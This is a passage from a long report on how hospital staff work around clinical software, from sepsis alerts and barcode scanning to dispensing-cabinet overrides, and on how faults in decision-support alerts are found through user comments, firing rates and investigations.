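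The missing hours may have been substantial. If each of the 21 patients a day needed ten minutes of reading and talking, which is only a guess, the nurses would have spent three and a half hours a day on this work, or nearly 1,300 hours a year. Sendak and colleagues put the staff time for the whole project at about 8,000 hours, not counting students and trainees. At the guessed rate, the nurses' work would exceed that total in a little over six years.

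### When nurses filter the alerts, and when nobody does

Duke's nurses at first had to phone about every high-risk patient. At another hospital system, described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received each alert and decided whether to involve a doctor. They passed on about 55% of the alerts. The model was associated with lower mortality. Patients whose alerts reached a doctor were more likely to get antibiotics on time, and the researchers suggest that the nurses' screening also spared doctors unnecessary alerts.

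The nurses' filtering left a count, unlike most of the workarounds described so far. But the 55% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to the other patients. If few of them had sepsis, the nurses were quietly correcting a model that flagged too many people, but if many did, they were blocking useful warnings. The link with faster antibiotics is also ambiguous, because nurses probably passed on the alerts for patients who looked sickest, and doctors would have treated those patients sooner anyway.

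At Duke, nurses had to persuade doctors to take the software seriously, but staff can also give a flag too much authority. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada hospital where a sepsis flag led the charge nurse to tell a colleague, Adam Hart, to take a newly arrived patient to a room immediately and start intravenous fluids. The charge nurse gave this instruction before the bedside nurse had assessed the patient.

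Some hospitals now let the software activate the rapid response team automatically. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of one such alert. The change was associated with fewer deaths in hospital and more activations. Nurses no longer have to decide whether to call the team or find a tactful way to do it, which removes much of the repair work seen at Duke. But the team now has to examine patients whom a nurse might have screened out. To measure this added work, a hospital would need to record how many activations were unnecessary and how long the team spent on them.

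### Photographs that the software rejected

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the model's performance and the nurses' work. The system was about 90% accurate, but according to WIRED it rejected more than 20% of patients' images in the clinics, for reasons such as variable lighting.

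When the software rejects a photograph, it fails obviously, as Bainbridge wanted automation to do. The nurse knows at once that there is no result. The software can record the rejection but not all the work that follows, such as darkening a room, retaking the photograph or explaining to the patient why they need to see a specialist.

An accuracy figure can also leave out rejections, just as a scanning rate leaves out drugs without barcodes. Suppose the software rejects 20 of every 100 patients' photographs and reads 90% of the rest correctly, so that 72 patients get a correct result at the first attempt. An overseer who saw only the 90% would not know that a fifth of the patients had left without an answer or had needed more of a nurse's time.

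These clinics used the system several years ago, and newer software may handle poor photographs better. The study is still a useful warning about tests on stored images, because those images usually come from people who had the time and equipment to take them well.

### Radiologists who set the tool aside

Staff may also do nothing with a tool's output, even when it is good. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or judge a child's bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

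Radiologists in only one department regularly used the AI's results in their final decisions. They had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they could see for themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI had little influence on their conclusions.

All three departments had AI in use, and a hospital that counted scans processed by the software would see no difference between them. This is another case of quiet disuse, which has the opposite effect on a tool's reputation from silent correction. When staff ignore a sound tool, the hospital may conclude that it doesn't help patients, even though its benefit hasn't been tested.

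The fieldwork covered an earlier generation of tools, which radiologists may have had good reason to be wary of. Knowable Magazine now describes AI in radiology as matching or exceeding the performance of human doctors. Ignoring it therefore does patients more harm than it used to. An overseer can't assume that a worker who rejects the tool's advice is helping the patient, and would have to check the eventual diagnosis to find out whether the worker or the tool was right.

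The emergency doctors at Duke thought they were already good at spotting sepsis and that Sepsis Watch would be more useful to trainees or smaller hospitals. They also pointed to real faults, such as at least two cases in which patients went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. But several asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught, which suggests they knew their own record might be incomplete.

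### Work that fades and work that stays

Any new tool causes confusion for a while. If the extra work disappears once people get used to the tool, a hospital can count it as an installation cost, but if the work continues because the tool keeps producing false alarms or breaking down, it is a running cost.

At Duke, some of the work diminished over time. Doctors gradually learned who was calling and why, and relations with the nurses improved. After the interviews, the developers also stopped requiring a call when a doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis, which in effect made a sensible shortcut the official procedure. Other tasks had no obvious end, as the following table suggests. The second and third columns are inferences from the design of the app and its weekly report.

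| Nurse's task | What the weekly report could show | Would it fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the programme to doctors | Nothing | Mostly |
| Read the chart before phoning | A longer stay on the first page | Not while scores come without reasons |
| Group calls or wait for a good moment | A longer stay on the first page | Perhaps, as trust grows |
| Talk a doctor through a false alarm | A longer stay on the first page | Only if the model or the threshold improves |
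| Chase tests and antibiotics | More treatments given on time | No |

The nurses also kept a standardised paper form alongside the tablet. A new version of the app in January 2019 gave them more space for comments and showed which tests a doctor had already ordered, but the developers did not intend it to replace the paper. The pilot was too short to establish whether the paper form filled a temporary gap in the software or met a lasting need.

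Breakdowns add a smaller but continuing amount of work. Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during its six-month pilot, which is excellent for new hospital software, but nurses would still have had to manage without it for roughly 29 hours.

Sandhu and colleagues interviewed 15 doctors and nurses between January and April 2019, within six months of the launch, so they could see early misunderstandings clear up but little of what happened later. Four of the 15 had helped design the programme and may have been inclined to think well of it. Elish and Watkins's research began before the launch and lasted about two years, which makes it better evidence that repair work continued after the first few weeks. But they described the repair work without measuring it, so their study can't show how quickly it declined.

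Tests of other models suggest that false alarms are not just an early problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered the second version of a sepsis model that the health-records company Epic supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. Across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, the updated model was reasonably good at ranking patients by risk, but it produced a great many alerts, and only a small share were correct. The researchers advise hospitals to organise their work so that staff can manage the false positives. The study measured the model's accuracy and did not examine how staff responded, though they must check each flagged patient or decide not to.

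A study of a dementia unit provides more direct evidence of continuing work. *Caring for intelligent machines*, an ethnographic conference paper by Rubini and Miele, describes staff who use an AI system called Ancelia to monitor residents at night. The staff continually adjust the alarm settings to reduce false triggers and to allow for how independent each resident is. Because residents' abilities change, a setting that suits someone this month may be wrong the next, so staff would need to keep making adjustments even if the software had no defects.

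When the network fails, the care workers go back to watching the corridor themselves. They have also turned a tablet meant to be carried into a fixed workstation, because they need their hands free to care for people. That workaround took effort to set up but probably very little afterwards. The paper's summary gives no hours or alarm counts, so it shows that these kinds of work exist but not how much of a night shift they take up.

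The distinction matters most when a tool moves to another hospital. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two of its community hospitals in 2019 and licensed the model to a company. Researchers have since tested it on 205,005 patient visits at four emergency departments in another health system, Summa Health. A test like this can show whether the scores remain accurate in a new place, but the hospital still needs a nurse to read the chart, phone the doctor and make sure the antibiotics arrive.

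### Voice agents and scribes

AI now also deals with patients directly. In December 2026, Hughes reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute was extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

This may well have saved the nurses a good deal of time. But a call that doesn't go straight to a nurse can still reach one later, and the nurse may have to read the agent's summary, ring the patient back or sort out a misunderstanding. To calculate the net time saved, the institute would need to count that work and any patients who gave up and phoned again. Duke has an advantage because its own nurses have already shown it where to look for this extra work.

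AI scribes and tools that draft replies to patients can leave a better record of what staff changed, if the hospital keeps the drafts. But counting the changes would be misleading, because one doctor may rewrite an accurate note for style while another deletes a single invented symptom. An unedited note is also ambiguous, because the draft may have needed no changes or the doctor may have signed it without reading it.

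Timing data have a similar weakness. Software can record how long a note stayed open on a screen, but not whether the doctor was checking it or talking to the next patient. To estimate the fault rate and the catch rate, a hospital would have to compare a sample of drafts with recordings of the consultations and see which errors remained in the signed notes. It would have to repeat this after each major update, because both rates may change.

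## Counts and machine logs: how common workarounds are and what they signal

Fieldwork has shown that nurses scan copied wristbands and carry drugs in batches, but not how often they do either. To find out, researchers have to watch nurses give thousands of doses or extract hundreds of thousands of records from a hospital's computers.

### Workarounds in four Dutch hospitals

Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, analysed observations from four of the eight Dutch hospitals that were using barcode scanning when they planned their research. Between 2014 and 2016, three trained pharmacy students followed nurses on medication rounds. The nurses knew a student was watching them but not exactly what the student was recording, a method called disguised observation. After each round, the student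 compared the notes with the ward's procedures to decide whether a workaround had occurred.

The students observed 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients and recorded at least one workaround in 3,633 of the doses (62.7%). Some of these may have been slips, because a nurse who forgets to scan an inhaler has also departed from the procedure.

The team's 2018 paper on the same data, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, gives the share as 66%, which would be about 3,820 of the same 5,793 doses. The 2020 figure is better to use because it comes with a count, and the breakdowns by time of day and by staffing both add up to that count. The 2020 paper also cites the earlier one as the source of its figure, so the 66% is probably a slip.

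The most common workarounds, 1,307 of them, were procedural, such as not scanning at all. Another 1,017 involved the patient scan, for example because the patient had no wristband, and 400 involved the drug scan, as when a nurse scanned drugs for several patients together or ignored an alert. The 2018 abstract gives these as 36%, 28% and 11%, which are shares of the workarounds, not of all doses. Nurses skipped scanning altogether for at most 23% of doses.

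The students recorded a workaround in 94% of doses between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m., compared with 54% in the early morning round. On shifts with six or more patients per nurse, 85% of doses involved a workaround, compared with 45% on shifts with five or fewer. Nurses with more than two years' experience worked around the system about as often as newer ones, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main reason.

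The staffing figures are hard to interpret because the four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each used software from a different vendor. If the two busier hospitals also had the clumsier software, some of the apparent effect of staffing would be due to the software. The statistical model allowed for differences between wards and between nurses, but four hospitals are too few to separate the effects of staffing and software cleanly.

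The pattern by day of the week is weaker still. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that workarounds are more likely on busy weekdays than on quiet Sundays, but Sunday had the highest raw rate of workarounds of any day, at 70%. Its rate was lowest only after the model adjusted for wards, nurses and other factors.

### Do workarounds cause errors?

In the 2018 paper, doses with a workaround had about three times the odds of a medication error. The odds ratio was 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Odds are the number of doses with an error divided by the number without one. If 10% of doses without a workaround had an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would mean that about 25% of doses with a workaround did.

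Omissions, where the patient didn't get a dose they should have had, made up 78% of the errors. Drugs that nobody had ordered made up 8% and wrong doses 6%. Scanners are best at catching errors other than omissions, because a scan can't directly check a drug that the nurse never picked up. A nurse who follows the list on the scanner's screen may be less likely to forget a dose, but there are other explanations for the link.

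A heavy workload can lead to both workarounds and errors. A nurse with seven patients who is running late may skip the scans and also forget a tablet. Faulty equipment can have the same effect, since a nurse whose scanner has a flat battery may give drugs from memory. An error can also come before the missed scan. If a drug is missing from the trolley, the nurse can't scan it or give it. In all these cases, the patient would still miss the dose even if a manager forced the nurse to scan every available drug.

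Statistical adjustment helps only with measured causes. The researchers recorded staffing as the number of occupied beds per nurse on the ward, which would not show that one nurse had spent half an hour with a patient who collapsed. Their analysis also didn't include whether the scanner worked that day.

Van der Veen and colleagues suggest a trial in which pharmacy technicians, rather than nurses, give the drugs. That might well reduce both workarounds and errors, but it would change the workload and the person doing the job at the same time, so it wouldn't show whether workarounds cause errors. A better test would be to repair or replace the scanners on randomly chosen wards and leave staffing unchanged. If errors fell along with workarounds on those wards, workload could not be the whole explanation.

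The students were supposed to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, but they never had to in 5,793 doses. They may have missed some, but most of the errors behind the odds ratio apparently would not have caused serious harm.

### Scanning rates on five London wards

Scanner logs cover far more doses than a few observers can watch, and they show how practice changes over time. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (Man, Blandford and colleagues, 2025) analysed 613,868 doses from five wards of a London NHS trust. The records covered the first 16 months after the trust introduced scanning, from April 2019 to July 2020.

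Nurses scanned 67% of drugs on one urology ward but only 5.6% on the acute medical ward, the busiest, where they gave 40% of all doses. Scanning on the acute ward started at about 25% and fell to about 5%. On the two urology wards it started above 50% and had halved by the end. An evaluator would have formed a much better impression of the system in the first month than a year later.

One neurology ward instead increased the share of drugs it scanned from under 20% to over 55%. A senior nurse there had started a campaign with the slogan "we scan because we can", which praised the staff who scanned most and gave nurses a chance to discuss problems with the scanners. The increase came during the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably reduced scanning on some wards, partly because nurses had trouble taking scanners into isolation rooms.

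A nurse who didn't scan had to choose a reason from a menu. On four of the five wards, the most common choice for drugs was "barcode unreadable", which was the first item on the menu and accounted for between 44% and 75% of the reasons. One of the researchers watched nurses in other parts of the trust and saw some in busy areas dismiss the prompt without trying to scan. A manager who trusted the log might spend money on better labels when nurses hadn't tried to scan the existing ones. Some of the unspecified scanning failures in the American override logs may also have been recorded without an attempt to scan.

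The trust also logged alerts that warned of a mismatch. Four of the wards had 586 of these alerts in September 2020, and nurses changed what they were doing after 216 of them (37%). They were most likely to do so when they had scanned the wrong patient's wristband (93 of 114 alerts, or 82%). This is good evidence that scanning can interrupt a mix-up.

But 216 changes of action don't equal 216 prevented errors, because some alerts are false. A nurse who correctly gives two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose may get a warning about the wrong medication. Man and colleagues caution that counting alerts can therefore overstate the benefit of scanning. They left out the acute ward because its nurses scanned so little. A ward that stops scanning will have no mismatch alerts, so an overseer who looked only at alerts might think it was the safest ward in the hospital.

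### Would more scanning make patients safer?

Grailey, Brazier and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the barcode*, tested whether feedback could raise scanning rates at a London trust where nurses scanned 0% to 20% of doses, depending on the ward. For 18 weeks from August 2021, five wards received weekly feedback that the researchers designed with nurses. It used three ideas from behavioural science: making a task more like a game, choosing who delivers a message, and choosing how to word it. Fourteen control wards got no feedback.

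The average scanning rate on the five wards rose from 15.0% to 38.1%. To estimate how much of this rise was due to the feedback, the researchers used a difference-in-difference analysis, which compares the change on the five wards with the change on the others over the same weeks. Anything that affected the whole trust equally, such as a software update, should cancel out. Most of the gain came in the first six weeks, before the rate levelled off well below Grailey and colleagues' ultimate target of 95%. The researchers did not choose the five wards at random, so staff there may have been unusually willing to take part.

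The trial is good evidence that low-cost feedback can get nurses to scan more. In *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning*, Scan4Safety, an NHS programme that promotes barcodes to improve patient safety, calls the evidence particularly valuable for hospitals that are introducing scanning. It is valuable for that purpose, but the trial measured scans, not medication errors, so a hospital would need other evidence to conclude that its patients were safer.

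Suppose a ward increases its scans from 15 to 38 per 100 doses. If nurses scan the real wristband at the bedside every time, they check 23 more doses. If half of the new scans are of copied wristbands, they properly check only 11 or 12 more, but the scanning rate is still 38%. Competing on scanning rates gives nurses a reason to keep a copy handy as well as to scan more.

The types of drugs that the extra scans cover also matter. On the acute ward in Man and colleagues' study, tablets and capsules were much more likely to be scanned than liquids. On one of the urology wards, inhalers were among the least likely to be scanned. A ward could raise its overall rate a good deal by scanning more tablets while leaving most of its injections unchecked. A breakdown by type of drug would reveal this gap, which a single percentage hides.

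A few researchers have counted errors as well as scans. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* covers six wards of a Dutch university hospital between 2018 and 2020, before and after the hospital introduced scanning and began packing single doses by machine. Observers found errors in 19.5% of 1,490 doses before the change and 15.8% of 1,630 afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. Because scanning and machine packing began at the same time, the packaging may explain some of the drop. The study also had no control group.

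The wider evidence on whether barcodes reduce medication errors is mixed. Van der Veen's thesis *Information technology and medication safety* (2018) cites a review in which three studies found significantly fewer errors after hospitals introduced barcodes and one found significantly more, mostly wrong doses and wrong times. Most of the favourable evidence comes from the United States, according to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, the plan for a study at three NHS trusts. The researchers intend to watch nurses give drugs and assess which of the system's alerts were clinically important.

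More scanning probably makes patients safer when nurses scan real wristbands at the bedside, since scanning has stopped some wrong drugs from being given in Norway and some patient mix-ups in London.

### Which cabinet overrides were necessary?

Dispensing cabinets record every override, so overrides are easy to count, but deciding which ones the patient needed is harder. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, requires them to review whether overrides were appropriate, according to a Drug Topics article on a toolkit for evaluating overrides.

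Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, examined 445 overrides over ten weeks in a children's emergency department. They compared when the patient got the drug with when a pharmacist verified the order. An override had plausibly saved time in an emergency if the nurse gave the drug before the pharmacist had finished, but had apparently achieved nothing if the nurse gave it afterwards. The researchers concluded that many of the overrides were avoidable and were not for emergencies.

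This test is better than a raw count, but it relies on hindsight. A nurse who opens the cabinet doesn't know whether the pharmacist will take two minutes or twenty. Some drugs also need preparing, and a nurse who takes one out early can prepare it while the pharmacist reviews the order. That override may have saved time even though the patient got the drug after the review. The test can also make an unnecessary override look necessary, since a nurse might give a routine painkiller before the review just because it was available.

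Unnecessary overrides can still point to a fault elsewhere. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on cabinets, lists causes including queues, poor training, confusion about which overrides the rules allow, and prescriptions that doctors enter late. If doctors on one ward often give a spoken order and type it in half an hour later, the nurses there will have a high override rate however careful they are. One remedy in the review is to make nurses select a clinical indication before the cabinet opens, so that administrators have a better idea of what to fix. Judging by the London scanners, the order of the choices on that menu would matter.

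Doctors' overrides of software alerts are just as ambiguous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which experts judged whether doctors were right to dismiss an alert. The share of overrides the experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A high override rate might therefore mean that the alerts are bad, that the doctors are careless, or both.

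### Reading the cranky comments

Many hospitals let a doctor type a few words when overriding an alert. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reading these comments noticed that some doctors sounded furious. When researchers looked into the alerts, they found that several were broken. One doctor had written "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" about an alert for low potassium, and the potassium level was indeed normal. The doctor had corrected the error and recorded it, but in a field that nobody routinely read.

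Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then checked the comments systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them had at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules, 4,868 in all, and compared what they described with the patient's chart and the rule's logic. A second reviewer went over the findings.

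The reviewers found that 62 rules were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were fine. They classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once when its stated logic meant it should not have. Rules that could be improved worked as written but ignored something important in the chart. For example, one reminded doctors to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, even in patients who were only using it as eye drops.

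The paper's abstract reports malfunctions in 26% of all active rules. That figure includes the 13 rules that only needed improvement, since 75 of 282 is 26.6%. The broken rules alone make up 22%. One wrong firing was enough to count a rule as broken, so this doesn't mean 22% of rules were usually wrong. But the reviewers didn't examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably broken too.

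Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the rules to put the faulty ones at the top. For this test, they counted both broken and improvable rules as faulty.

The simplest method divided the number of comments on a rule by the number of times the rule had fired. The second scored each rule by the share of its comments that matched a list of words, phrases and punctuation suggesting annoyance. To build the list, the researchers started with their own entries, searched the comments for matches, and added other signs of frustration they found there. They dropped any entry that matched too many harmless comments.

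The third method was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that sorts text into categories by the words it contains. A researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not. The program counted how often single words and pairs of words appeared in each group, then used those frequencies to label the remaining comments. Each rule's score was the share of its comments that the program labelled worth investigating.

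| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 12 | 0.5 |
| Comments per firing | 8 | 0.487 |
| Cranky word list | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking would have an area of 1. Because 75 of the 120 rules were faulty, a random list of 20 would contain about 12 of them, so the classifier's 17 is only a modest improvement. It also beat the word list by only one rule. Since the comments averaged 25 characters, Partners decided its staff could read all of them every day and dropped the classifier. The staff now get a daily email with the cranky comments highlighted.

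How often doctors commented on an alert was a poor guide to whether it was broken, because doctors comment for many reasons. A sound alert with many legitimate exceptions will attract a steady stream of polite explanations. A badly broken alert may fire so often that most people click past it without commenting, which lowers its comments per firing. The content of the comments was much more informative.

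The test favours the two successful methods because the reviewers found the faults by reading comments, and the methods also ranked the rules by their comments. The test would have counted a faulty rule as sound if no doctor had mentioned the fault.

### 623,270 comments at two health systems

In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) describe making this routine. They collected override comments at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Both institutions also added smiling, neutral and frowning faces that users could click to send feedback on alerts. The paper gives the period as 30 months, but its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span about 41.

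Users left 623,270 comments when overriding alerts and 2,639 through the face icons. Clinicians were already in the comment box when they overrode an alert, whereas clicking a face opened a separate window. Override comments at Mass General Brigham averaged about 315 a day, which a team could manage by reading them every working day. But users commented on only 1.8% of the alerts shown there and 0.9% of those shown at Vanderbilt.

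The researchers classified 200 pieces of feedback, 100 from each channel. In 19% the user said the alert had fired inappropriately, and in 14% that it had gone to the wrong person. Another 22% gave only a clinical reason for the override, such as "Patient discharging today", and 5% were compliments. Half of the sample came from the faces, which produced less than half of one per cent of all the comments, so these percentages don't represent the 623,270 override comments. The share of override comments that expose a fault is probably lower, because people who click on a feedback link are more likely to be complaining about the alert.

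Even so, a single comment can reveal a fault in an alert. An alert at one of the sites warned anaesthetists that a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. One user's comment, which a ranking by volume would never have picked out, said that the patient "already received beta blocker". The team discovered that the rule's list of beta blockers was missing a common one, and after they added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

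The faces helped the team catch a serious error. An alert meant for a small group of surgical patients went live by mistake for every adult in the system. Complaints came in through the faces within minutes of the clinics opening, sooner than a report made to the IT help desk reached the team. The team fixed the alert within four hours, by which time it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters.

Rubins and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how many comments led to a repair. Both systems also employ specialists in clinical software, but a small hospital might collect the same comments and have nobody to investigate them. Still, the cases show that overseers can learn about a fault from the workers who deal with it without asking them to file an incident report.

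### What the logs miss

Override comments can reveal problems only with alerts that fire. If a rule stops working altogether, doctors see no alert to override or complain about. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that such failures were particularly difficult to detect. Partners therefore also tracks how often each rule fires, since a sudden drop may mean that something has broken. Tracking can miss errors that comments might reveal, because a rule that has been wrong from its first day can fire at a steady rate.

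Some alerts do what their designers intended and still get in the way. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a reminder to verify the drugs a patient takes at home. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert fires if a doctor starts before the pharmacist has finished. Checking only whether the alert followed its rule would not reveal the problem.

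Clinicians don't always write anything useful, either. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff entered free text for less than 0.5% of them, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". They gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. These clinicians may have been as annoyed as the ones in Boston, but they left very little text that could be searched for cranky words.

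The two American systems had not yet extended their feedback tools to predictive models. Comments about those models would be harder to check than a comment about a potassium level, because a patient who doesn't look septic to the doctor may turn out septic the next day.

Any kind of log can miss workarounds that look like compliance, such as batch scanning and copied wristbands. To find out how many of the 3,633 Dutch workarounds a manager could have detected from the scanner's records alone, someone would have to compare those records with the students' notes from the same rounds.

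## Investigated failures: silent alerts and a fatal cabinet override

Investigators who reconstruct a single failure can examine source code, backup tapes and cabinet logs, and interview the people who were there. Nobody has time to do this for thousands of ordinary doses, so case reports are often the best evidence of how a fault gets past safeguards. It is hard to estimate from them how often this happens, because people investigate only the failures they notice, and mostly those that caused harm or looked strange.

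### A thyroid reminder that stopped for new patients

Patients who take amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly develop an underactive thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted them to have a thyroid test every year, and its outpatient record system reminded doctors to order one. The reminder was meant to appear if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

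In February 2013, the researcher Adam Wright demonstrated the system for a study that compared record systems from several vendors. The reminder failed to appear for several test patients who met both conditions. In their 2016 case series, Wright and colleagues trace the fault back more than three years:

1. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the reminder's rule, which still matched only code 40.
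2. Patients already on the drug kept code 40 in their records, so the reminder continued to work for them.
3. Patients who started the drug after the change had code 7099, so the rule did not recognise them. But no reminder was due until they had taken amiodarone for a year, and the fault had no visible effect during that time.
4. The number of reminders then fell slowly, as some patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new one.
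5. The day after the failed demonstration, the hospital's staff added the new code to the rule. The number of reminders jumped.

The researchers estimated how many reminders were missing by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for quiet weekends, and projecting it across the gap. By this estimate, the reminder should have fired 33,293 times but fired only 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. One patient can trigger several reminders, so fewer than 9,774 patients missed one. The researchers did not estimate how many patients missed a test or became ill as a result.

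The faulty reminder still fired about 20 times a day, so a manager who checked whether it was working would have seen plenty of activity.

### Three more faults at the same hospital

Wright and colleagues next plotted how often each of the 201 active alerts fired per day and looked for odd patterns. An alert that prompted doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, as Massachusetts law requires, had stopped firing in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had kept firing normally.

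Staff were supposed to record every change to a rule in a separate database, but the database showed no change to this one since 2006. The record system also logged changes automatically, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct what had happened. The researchers had old backup tapes restored and found that somebody had added conditions to the rule for the patient's sex and smoking status. Neither condition had a value to match, so the software treated both as false and the alert could not fire.

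The researchers suspect that someone meant to edit a different rule. Somebody later removed the two conditions, also without recording it. If that person had noticed the fault, the software's maintainers corrected it silently, and anyone relying on their change records would not have known that the alert had been off for 850 days.

The other two faults produced too many alerts. During a software upgrade, a programmer tidied up the reminder code in a way that should not have affected the reminders. Afterwards, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. An alert about chlamydia screening fired 5,950 times, when the researchers would have expected 332.

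The last fault began when a server restarted. A separate service that sorted drugs into classes stopped listing any drugs in the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin. The record system then prompted doctors to prescribe an antiplatelet drug to every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one. Users complained almost immediately, but the hospital took nearly three weeks to find the cause and fix it.

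| Alert affected | Cause | Duration | Estimated difference from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | Drug's code changed | Over three years | 9,774 too few |
| Lead test at age two | Stray conditions in the rule | 850 days | 176,708 too few |
| Many alerts | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 too many |
| Antiplatelet drugs | Faulty drug classification | 19 days | 69,592 too many |

The two faults that suppressed alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced extra alerts ended within weeks. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the researchers chose them as illustrations, but there are good reasons to expect this pattern.

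### Why a missing alert is hard to notice

A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder in a baby boy's record knows at once that something is wrong, but doctors usually have no reason to expect a thyroid reminder, because most patients don't need one. To notice that one was missing, the doctor would have to remember that the patient had been on amiodarone for a year, that the test was overdue and that the software normally points this out.

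A doctor who remembers that the test is overdue will probably just order it, making up for the fault without knowing there is one. Doctors who have forgotten the test need the reminder, but they are the least likely to notice that it is missing. In the earlier arithmetic, the catch rate could be quite high while the chance of a report stayed close to zero.

Tracking how often each alert fires, as Partners does, works best when the change is sudden. The change in the lead alert was immediately obvious on a graph. The thyroid reminder's firing rate fell so slowly that software comparing each week with the one before would probably have missed the decline.

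Wright and colleagues recommend testing rules in the live system after any related change, including rules that nobody meant to alter. In this case, a test record that listed amiodarone before November 2009 would presumably have kept code 40, and the rule would have passed every time, so only a record with the new code would have exposed the fault.

### Malfunctions at other hospitals

To find out whether other organisations had similar problems, the researchers surveyed a mailing list of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a health organisation's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction of clinical decision support, and 11 reported four or more a year. None was totally confident that their organisation could prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not at all confident.

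The survey makes it unlikely that the Boston hospital was an isolated case. Respondents most often blamed software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, both of which had caused trouble in Boston. But the 93% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all American hospitals with malfunctions, because the researchers describe their sample as unrepresentative, and officers who had a malfunction to report may have been more likely to reply.

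Asked how they had found the malfunctions, 24 of the 29 officers mentioned reports from users. Fourteen had noticed a fault while using the system themselves, nine mentioned routine testing and only six mentioned reviewing performance reports. (They could give more than one answer.)

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in a larger collection of cases. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States that used a variety of record systems. The researchers gathered the cases through site visits, surveys, firing rates and override data, then sorted them by cause, means of discovery, when they began and effect on the alert. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in conceiving it, and the introduction of new concepts or terms. Many of the faults made alerts fire for the wrong patients,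 but alerts that failed to fire were also common. The faults were discovered mainly through user reports.

This is strong evidence against any claim that staff never report faults. It still fits Tucker and Edmondson's finding that nurses rarely tell anyone about the problems they fix. A software fault usually affects many people, so even a low reporting rate can produce many reports. The upgrade in Boston produced about 859,000 unwanted alerts, and if users had reported only one in a thousand, the hospital would have received about 860 complaints. When a delivery robot sticks at one fire door, there may be only one porter to report it.

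Any ranking of the ways people discover malfunctions also leaves out the malfunctions nobody has discovered. If alerts that never fire tend to stay hidden, a collection of known cases will contain too few of them, and user reports will look more effective than they are.

User reports don't always reach the right person either. During the Boston investigation, Wright and colleagues were surprised to learn that users often knew about malfunctions, while software developers and the leaders responsible for patient safety mostly didn't. The leaders were also surprised by how often malfunctions occurred.

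These problems have persisted. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases of unwanted or missing alerts at various organisations. A common cause was a rule that failed to exclude forms of a drug that act only locally, much like the earlier case of cyclosporine eye drops.

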